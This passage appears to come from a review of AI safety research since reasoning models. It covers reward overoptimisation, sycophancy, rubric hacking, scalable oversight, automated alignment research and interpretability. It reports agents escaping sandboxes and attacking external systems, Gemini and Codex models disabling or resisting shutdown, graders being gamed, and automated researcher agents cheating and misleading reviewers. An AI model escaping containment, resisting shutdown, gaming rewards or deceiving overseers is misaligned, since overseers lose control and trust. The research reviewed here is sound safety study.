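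OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold reduction in the share that would attack infrastructure may not be enough. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack without the safeguards and 0.05% would with them, the number of attackers would fall from 1,000 to 10, but any one of those 10 could share a way out with the other agents.

Anthropic tested the role of training directly by training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is better evidence about causes than OpenAI's finding that probing rose during training, because Anthropic had a comparison. But Anthropic chose the environments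 for their flaws, and another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment does not show how much ordinary training contributed to the real incidents.

But ordinary training does contain such flaws. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfiguration. In February, it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking.

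Weak containment explains why the agents could reach real systems, but not why so many continued after recognising that they had gone too far. A sealed sandbox would have kept Opus 4.7 away from a real company without making it more likely to stop. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. But Anthropic's internal model stopped by itself and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, so goal-driven training does not always override restrictions.

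Isolation is also much less useful once people start using a model. Developers can seal off a hacking test, but a computer-use agent often needs the live web. In those cases, developers have to rely on the model's training, on monitors that can block an action before it runs, and on limits to what the agent's accounts can do.

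## Research on reward models and human preferences after verifiable rewards

When developers cannot isolate an agent, they rely on its training. Before reasoning models, much of the safety research on training was about RLHF: how far developers could optimize against a reward model, why models flatter people, and whose preferences the data recorded. Training with verifiable rewards requires neither a reward model nor human preferences, so it could have made this research obsolete.

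Developers mostly added verifiable rewards to preference training instead of replacing it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through a preference stage before training on verifiable rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rewards for its ChatGPT models cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

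### How far developers can push a reward model

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared to train it. Optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual answers that score well, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting loss of quality. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, then optimised against the proxies.

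Their simplest method was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. This moves the output away from the starting model by a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* sets the initial gain and *β* sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The slope, *α* − 2*βd*, reaches zero at *d* = *α*/2*β*, so true quality peaks there, at *α*²/4*β*. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

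If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, quality peaks with a gain of 1 at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a gain of only about 0.66, even though the proxy's score is higher. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger proxy reward models and more data reduced the loss of true quality. The KL penalty did no more than stopping training early would, although this result could depend on the training settings. DeepSeek may therefore have lost little true quality by nearly removing the penalty from R1's training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that learn from preferences without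 a separate reward model.

### When the proxy is a test suite

A test suite returns a pass or a fail, so there is no score to keep pushing up. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of being correct and passing, and a probability *f* of being wrong and passing anyway. If a system keeps sampling until something passes, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

*p* / (*p* + *f*).

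If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct and passing the test, and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing anyway, the first answer to pass has a 71% chance of being correct, whether it comes on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that imperfect tests limit accuracy, however much computing is used. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. A likely reason is that models tend to pass early on problems they can solve, so later passes come increasingly from problems they cannot solve.

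The general lesson of the 2022 curve therefore still applies, but its formula does not. Resampling leaves *f* unchanged, while training can increase it by teaching the model to game the tests. If *f* is zero, there is no ceiling and this form of over-optimisation does not occur.

Gao and colleagues also warned that their curve might not hold for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models they studied were too weak to do. OpenAI has since reported that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. A curve fitted to GPT-3-era models is therefore a poor guide to how hard developers can safely optimise current ones.

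If a proxy reward is crude enough, optimizing it may not improve the true reward at any point in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model with a reward based on surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The usual explanation is that RLHF causes it, because people like agreeable answers, the reward model learns this preference, and training then reinforces such answers.

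The best-known example of this explanation is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

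OpenAI's tests had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released it. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to catch a fault that comes from rewarding what users like. Two years earlier, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) had warned in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training and evaluation failures will be correlated when both depend on human approval.

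After the GPT-4o sycophancy incident, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

The episode shows that a preference reward can make sycophancy worse, but it doesn't show that preference rewards are the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models after each stage of training. When the models had learned only from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

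Figures for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 show that sycophancy rose in five of six comparisons after the verifiable-reward stage. Three of the rises were 1.5 points or less and may be noise, but OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The comparison does not show what in that stage was responsible.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that researchers have been measuring two different behaviours as sycophancy. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model they tested already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The other is dropping a correct answer when the user objects. When the user objected without giving a reason, pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training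 dropped them more often.

The two papers seem to conflict on this second behaviour, because Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models abandoned correct answers very often. But the simulated users in that study later offered arguments and citations, which a model may treat as evidence. If Yao and colleagues are right, changing the preference stage might make a model firmer under pressure without stopping it from deferring to claims in the prompt.

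Sycophancy is also still common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products that September. All of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and this imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024. A one-sided answer is only a rough sign of flattery, since some users are right, but the result provides no evidence that reasoning models solved the problem.

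### Preference data and the problems listed in 2023

Casper and colleagues listed 23 problems with RLHF. They considered 13 tractable within RLHF and 10 fundamental, meaning a full solution would need a different method.

Several problems concern the data. In the reviewed work, annotators agreed with each other or with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, and a single reward model resolves such disagreements in favor of the majority. Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. For example, if people always value answer A at 1, but value answer B at 10 in 40% of comparisons and at 0 in the rest, A wins 60% of comparisons even though B's average value is 4.

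For mathematics and code with good tests, verifiable rewards remove many of these problems. Nobody has to compare answers, so tired annotators and persuasive wrong answers do not matter. But a policy can still exploit an imperfect proxy, be vulnerable to adversarial prompts or produce less varied outputs. It can also behave badly in new situations even if every reward in training was correct, which matters more for an agent with access to real systems than for a chatbot.

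The data problems remain for conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the 2022 work and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

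where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, further optimisation has little left to gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √ln *M* by only about 40%. The experiments supported the formula, even with a third of the labels flipped. However, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. The formula also treats quality as one number that everyone agrees on, so it does not help developers decide whose preferences to collect.

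Some developers now collect preference data from ordinary use. *The Verification Horizon* describes extracting training signals from what coding agents' users write and do, which raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. The paper argues that users can be trusted because they judge code by whether it is useful to them. This argument is reasonable for software, because users can see whether it works, but weaker for personal advice, where the GPT-4o ratings went wrong.

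### Rubrics and model judges

No program can check whether an essay is persuasive, medical advice is sound or a literature review covers the right questions. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks, developers increasingly give a language model a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and let it act as judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

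*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*,

where *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *wⱼ* is that criterion's weight. An answer that meets criteria weighted 1.0 and 0.3 but misses one weighted 0.7 earns 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

The experiments used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards from a judge model. On 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, the trained model scored 23.9% when the judge had simply rated each answer and 35.9% when the judge had also used a rubric. With the rubric, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall score, which worked better than a weighted sum of scores for each criterion. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main HealthBench results, so part of the gain may reflect how that model grades. A relative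 gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is smaller but harder to explain that way.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked this kind of training with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, the panel reviewed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, roughly as the 2022 curve would suggest. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

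Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. HealthBench is also weaker evidence of quality than it appears, because its criteria have the same bias.

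Training on a judge's scores can reintroduce sycophancy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where the bias includes sycophancy and a preference for long answers. Training can therefore raise the score by increasing the bias.

Researchers have started to make rubrics and judges harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout*, as described in *RubricArmor* (2026), leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* itself repairs the rubric before training. *The Verification Horizon* found that models could exploit judges that read only a web page's code by writing more code, while a judge that operated the finished page in a browser resisted this.

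### Obsolete or moved

There are three arguments that research on reward models and human preferences is obsolete. First, reasoning models made their largest gains on mathematics and code, where better tests now improve safety more than better preference data does. Second, preference training is a small part of some training recipes, such as the final 400 steps for R1. Third, if sycophancy mostly arises before the preference stage, research on reward models could not have fixed it.

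The argument that they moved depends on rubrics, because a model that scores answers against a rubric is a learned reward even if no one trained it on human comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking the way the 2022 experiments did, by comparing the training judge with a stronger "gold" judge.

Publication counts cannot show whether research on reward models and human preferences declined, because catalogues of safety research changed their categories too much between 2024 and 2025. The number of papers is unlikely to have collapsed, since papers on rubric hacking appeared in May, June, August and October 2026 and sycophancy is still an active subject. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) studied excessive compliments. It is plausible that these subjects' share of safety research fell, because work on agents and written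 reasoning grew quickly, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The case for a shift is strongest in over-optimisation research. Its central question is how far a developer can optimise a model against an imperfect score, and this now applies to scores from judges and test suites as well as reward models. The old formulas, however, need fresh testing on models that reason about their graders. Sycophancy research did not need to shift, because verifiable rewards never addressed sycophancy. The theory that preference training is its main cause has weakened, but the evidence against it came from comparing training stages, not from the arrival of reasoning models.

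Research on preference data lost the most relevance. Comparisons are unnecessary where a program can check the answer, and rubrics can replace some of them elsewhere. But people still influence what a rubric rewards. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones (35.9% and 34.8%) when the model was given a reference answer, and worse (32.0%) when it was not. The old questions about whose judgement to collect and how good it is therefore apply to the people who write the reference answers and choose the criteria. The 2023 list is still useful for the same reason, although many of its data problems don't apply to tasks with a reliable checker.

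## Methods for supervising work that no program can check

A rubric works only if someone can list in advance what a good answer contains. This isn't possible for much important work, including much of safety research, such as choosing which experiment to run, forecasting how a future model might fail, or judging whether the evidence for a model's safety is sound. In this kind of work, a wrong answer can look as good as a right one.

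Researchers in scalable oversight were working on this problem years before o1. Their best-known methods are process supervision, debate and weak-to-strong generalisation, which are all meant to get more supervision out of limited human judgement.

### Scoring each step

Process supervision rewards the steps of a solution, not only its final answer. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this method. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those labels. The reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. A five-step solution with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 scores about 0.32, so one doubtful step gives the solution a low score even if its final answer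 is right.

When picking the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, this reward model chose a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Lightman and colleagues also saw a safety benefit, because the method rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. However, they used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

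DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 but abandoned them. It found steps in general reasoning hard to define and hard to judge automatically, and it expected the policy to hack any model trained to judge them. R1-Zero learned to reason well from rewards based on final answers alone. The safety argument for process rewards also weakened when Baker and colleagues showed that penalising a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its cheating. Step labels for mathematics reward correctness rather than innocent-looking intentions, so they don't necessarily cause the same concealment. But training a model to write steps that a grader rates highly reduces its incentive to write down what it is actually doing.

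One way around this conflict is to grade the argument in the model's answer but not its chain of thought. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) did this for proofs, which have no final number to match. One model read each proof, listed its flaws and scored it, and a further step checked whether those flaws were real. Training used the scores as rewards, and the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. Proofs are a favourable case because mathematicians usually agree about an error once someone points it out.

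### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue for different answers while a person decides who won. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy. The judge does not have to understand the whole question. If the debaters disagree about whether a 10,000-line program is safe, they can narrow the dispute to one function and then to one line, which the judge can read.

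The paper drew an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks a single argument can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. In a small experiment, the judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Having debaters choose the pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

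The best-known tests of debate with language models predate reasoning models. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found a similar advantage when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but mixed results otherwise. Much of the benefit may therefore come from debaters quoting useful passages. Quoting would help less with a research plan that everyone can already read.

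Debate also has a theoretical weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can support a false claim with 100 subclaims, one of which is wrong, chosen so that neither side can tell which one. If the honest debater has to identify the wrong subclaim, it loses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that one side, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. If each gets 99% and the subclaims are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator can reject the claim without finding the flaw. The other side, the prover, can dispute an estimate, and the debate then moves to that subclaim.

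Under this protocol, an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. The guarantee assumes that conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the estimates, which is a serious restriction. For example, if a claim depends on 100 independent subclaims, raising the probability of each from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability that all are true from about 37% to about 90%. A true claim that can only be supported by such a long chain might therefore fail to convince. The result is theoretical and does not show how trained models would behave.

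### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a model learns from a supervisor that is expected to make mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. The large model can outperform its teacher if it already learned how to do the task in pretraining and the labels serve only to indicate which task to do.

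The usual measure is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on weak labels, and *c* is its accuracy after training on correct ones. If these are 60%, 84% and 90%, the PGR is 24/30, or 0.8. With a GPT-2-level teacher and a method that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

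In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem of weak-to-strong supervision to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how the agents propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on a chat dataset, beating a baseline that human researchers had tuned. This took 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000.

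Calculating *c* requires correct labels, so the agents were optimizing a score that can be computed only for questions whose answers are already known. A method they found might also work on questions without known answers, but the agents could not have searched for it there.

Even with a score, such a search is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and they often misunderstood what a metric was meant to measure.

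### Ten failures with benchmarks

A larger study from August 2026 shows how much automated research can do with good measurements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, write a short paper describing its next method and submit code that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks as

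closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

the share of the distance to a perfect score that the method covered. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes uneven progress. Shares of 80%, 80% and 5% have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

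The share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

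Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, which may reflect the difficulty of getting a method right the first time more than a lack of human ingenuity. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for people. The 20% appears to be an average over the human ideas, and the best of the six closed more than half of the gap.

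The researchers also used reasoning models as critics. One copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before training and blocked the use of benchmark data, while another monitor checked that the short paper described the code accurately. A later review, which included the agents' chains of thought, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, though the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

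Another experiment resembles a more realistic version of weak-to-strong supervision. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit covering the ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. But Sonnet had been optimising against that same audit, while the full training had broader aims.

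### Choosing between research proposals

The agents never had to decide which failures were worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), also published in August, tested the closely related skill of choosing the better of two proposals for safety research. Anthropic explains why answers have to be checked against human judgement, and why the team looked for cases where people agree.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Different expectations about how AI systems behave caused 23% of disagreements, different weightings of importance, novelty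 and tractability caused 21%, and misreading a proposal caused 17%.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the others ranged down to about 41%. On 92 pairs, guessing has a standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points, so even Fable's result is barely distinguishable from chance. More reasoning seemed to help Fable, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Of the five models tested at several effort settings, only Fable improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

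Some of the models' mistakes had mundane causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models also judged them largely by how well they answered it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test had only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three more correct choices.

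Commenters on *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor Fable had a fair chance. The researchers had 150 minutes to read and discuss 15 proposals, or ten minutes each, while Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. These are good reasons to doubt that 60% is the limit of what models can do, but the short reading time also makes the human labels less authoritative. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its labels from peer reviewers' soundness scores for 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. This sample is much larger, but it tests whether a method is sound, not whether the question matters for safety.

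Models do far better at research judgement when an experiment returns a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem and had them design a series of experiments, which another agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute for its experiments than the best human expert to reach the same score, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks differ too much from choosing safety proposals to isolate the effect of feedback, but training on verifiable rewards would be expected to produce this contrast. Outside research, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI expects of its employees.

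### When checkable tasks run out

The older oversight methods have arguably faded. Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation each had only a handful of entries in the 2025 catalogue of safety research, and reasoning models became much more capable without either. Process supervision did worse than a competing method at the task it was designed for. The ten-failure study also found that many problems that once seemed to need clever oversight have usable benchmarks.

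Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the best argument on the other side in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which agents take over more and more safety research, including arguing that each new generation of models is safe. They worry that this could produce a catastrophically misleading safety case even if no agent is scheming. People will miss some errors on tasks they cannot judge well, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that because the agents share weights, training and data, their errors will be correlated.

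Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. If all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, that could be as high as 10%, which is 100 times the risk that a reader who assumed independence would expect. Human researchers share assumptions too, but probably fewer than copies of the same AI model do.

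UK AISI lists benchmarks for this kind of oversight among its research needs and is particularly concerned about AI systems that carry out AI research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that automated researchers could do much of the work of testing and improving oversight methods. The weak-to-strong results make that plausible for problems where researchers know the answer and can hide it from the supervisor. It is still unknown whether a method that works on those problems also works where nobody knows the answer, a question Burns and colleagues left open in 2023.

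Process supervision of a model's private reasoning probably deserved to fade. The problem that debate and weak-to-strong generalisation address does matter more now, but that is not evidence that either method solves it. Judging proposals would be a useful test, and a commenter on *TASTE* asked about letting several models debate them. The human discussions give some reason for caution, because agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements, although among strongly confident judgements it was 59% before discussion and 68% after.

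## Interpretability once models write out their reasoning

Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation supervise a model through its outputs, while interpretability researchers look inside the model to find out how it works. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the original hope of mechanistic interpretability, the field's most ambitious branch, as reverse-engineering a neural network, finding the circuits (groups of connected parts that together do one job) responsible for faults such as dishonesty, and redesigning them.

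One obstacle was that single neurons often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. To untangle the concepts, researchers trained a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a list of activations *a* as

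*a* ≈ *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*,

where *b* is a constant, each *dᵢ* is a pattern of activations that the autoencoder has learned, and *fᵢ* is how strongly that pattern is present. Almost all the *fᵢ* are zero for any one input. Ideally, each of these patterns, called latents, stands for one concept that a person can name.

Such methods mostly explain a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens and reads each one back in, so explaining one pass covers very little of how the model reached its answer.

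### The cheaper view

A chain of thought shows part of a model's reasoning process in ordinary language. Korbak and colleagues compare it to activations because outcome-only training does not directly supervise either. Reading activations takes special tools and access to the model's internals, whereas anyone who has the chain of thought can read it.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of what researchers can learn by reading a model's chain of thought and testing changes to its prompt. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by the conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When the researchers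 stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. They did not need to examine its activations, which would have taken substantial resources in such a large model.

The change to the prompt is better evidence than the chain of thought alone, which might have been unfaithful. But the explanation does not cover every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

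### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a way to measure how much one sentence of reasoning affects the answer. They had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. Some continuations from the earlier point began by repeating the sentence in other words, so the researchers kept only those that began with something different. They defined the sentence's importance as

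importance = *D*(*p*₀ ‖ *p*₁),

where *p*₀ is the distribution of final answers without the sentence, *p*₁ is the distribution with it, and *D* is the KL divergence between them.

In one of their problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first worked toward 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of answering correctly rose sharply.

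To see how the measure works, suppose that 30% of continuations without this sentence end in 19 and 70% in 20, compared with 90% and 10% with it. Its importance is then

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03.

A later sentence that does some of the arithmetic might raise the share of correct answers only from 88% to 90%, because the model would nearly always have done that arithmetic anyway. The sentence's importance would be about 0.002.

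An older method, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately. This misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model has by then chosen a calculation but not yet done it. Across all the problems, calculations scored highest with the older method, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked, scored highest with resampling.

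The evidence comes mainly from 20 chains of thought by one 14-billion-parameter model. Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention mechanism to measure which sentences later parts of the text drew on most. These measures correlated only weakly with resampling, at about 0.2. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would require about 14,400 per chain.

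Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can bring the idea back a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures how many times researchers must intervene to keep an idea out, and compares the original answers with those from chains where the idea never appears. This measures importance more accurately, but neither method can detect an influence that the model never writes down.

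Other work examined what reasoning training changes inside a model. In a project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model's token probabilities with those of its base model. The probabilities differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". Given that word, the base model could backtrack fairly well by itself. Venhoff and Arcuschin then generated text with the base model, using the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that training had largely taught the model when to use abilities it already had.

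### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler tool

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders performed worse than linear probes at the practical task of detecting harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 from its activations. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

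The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that contained harmful-looking text, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capital letters. The researchers had expected a probe based on a few latents to do better on these prompts than a linear probe, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

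The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe that used a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes lost 0.04 to 0.05 in AUROC when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

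The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped to clean the data. One latent that separated the two classes well responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. If this flaw had gone unnoticed, the linear probe might have learned the same accidental pattern.

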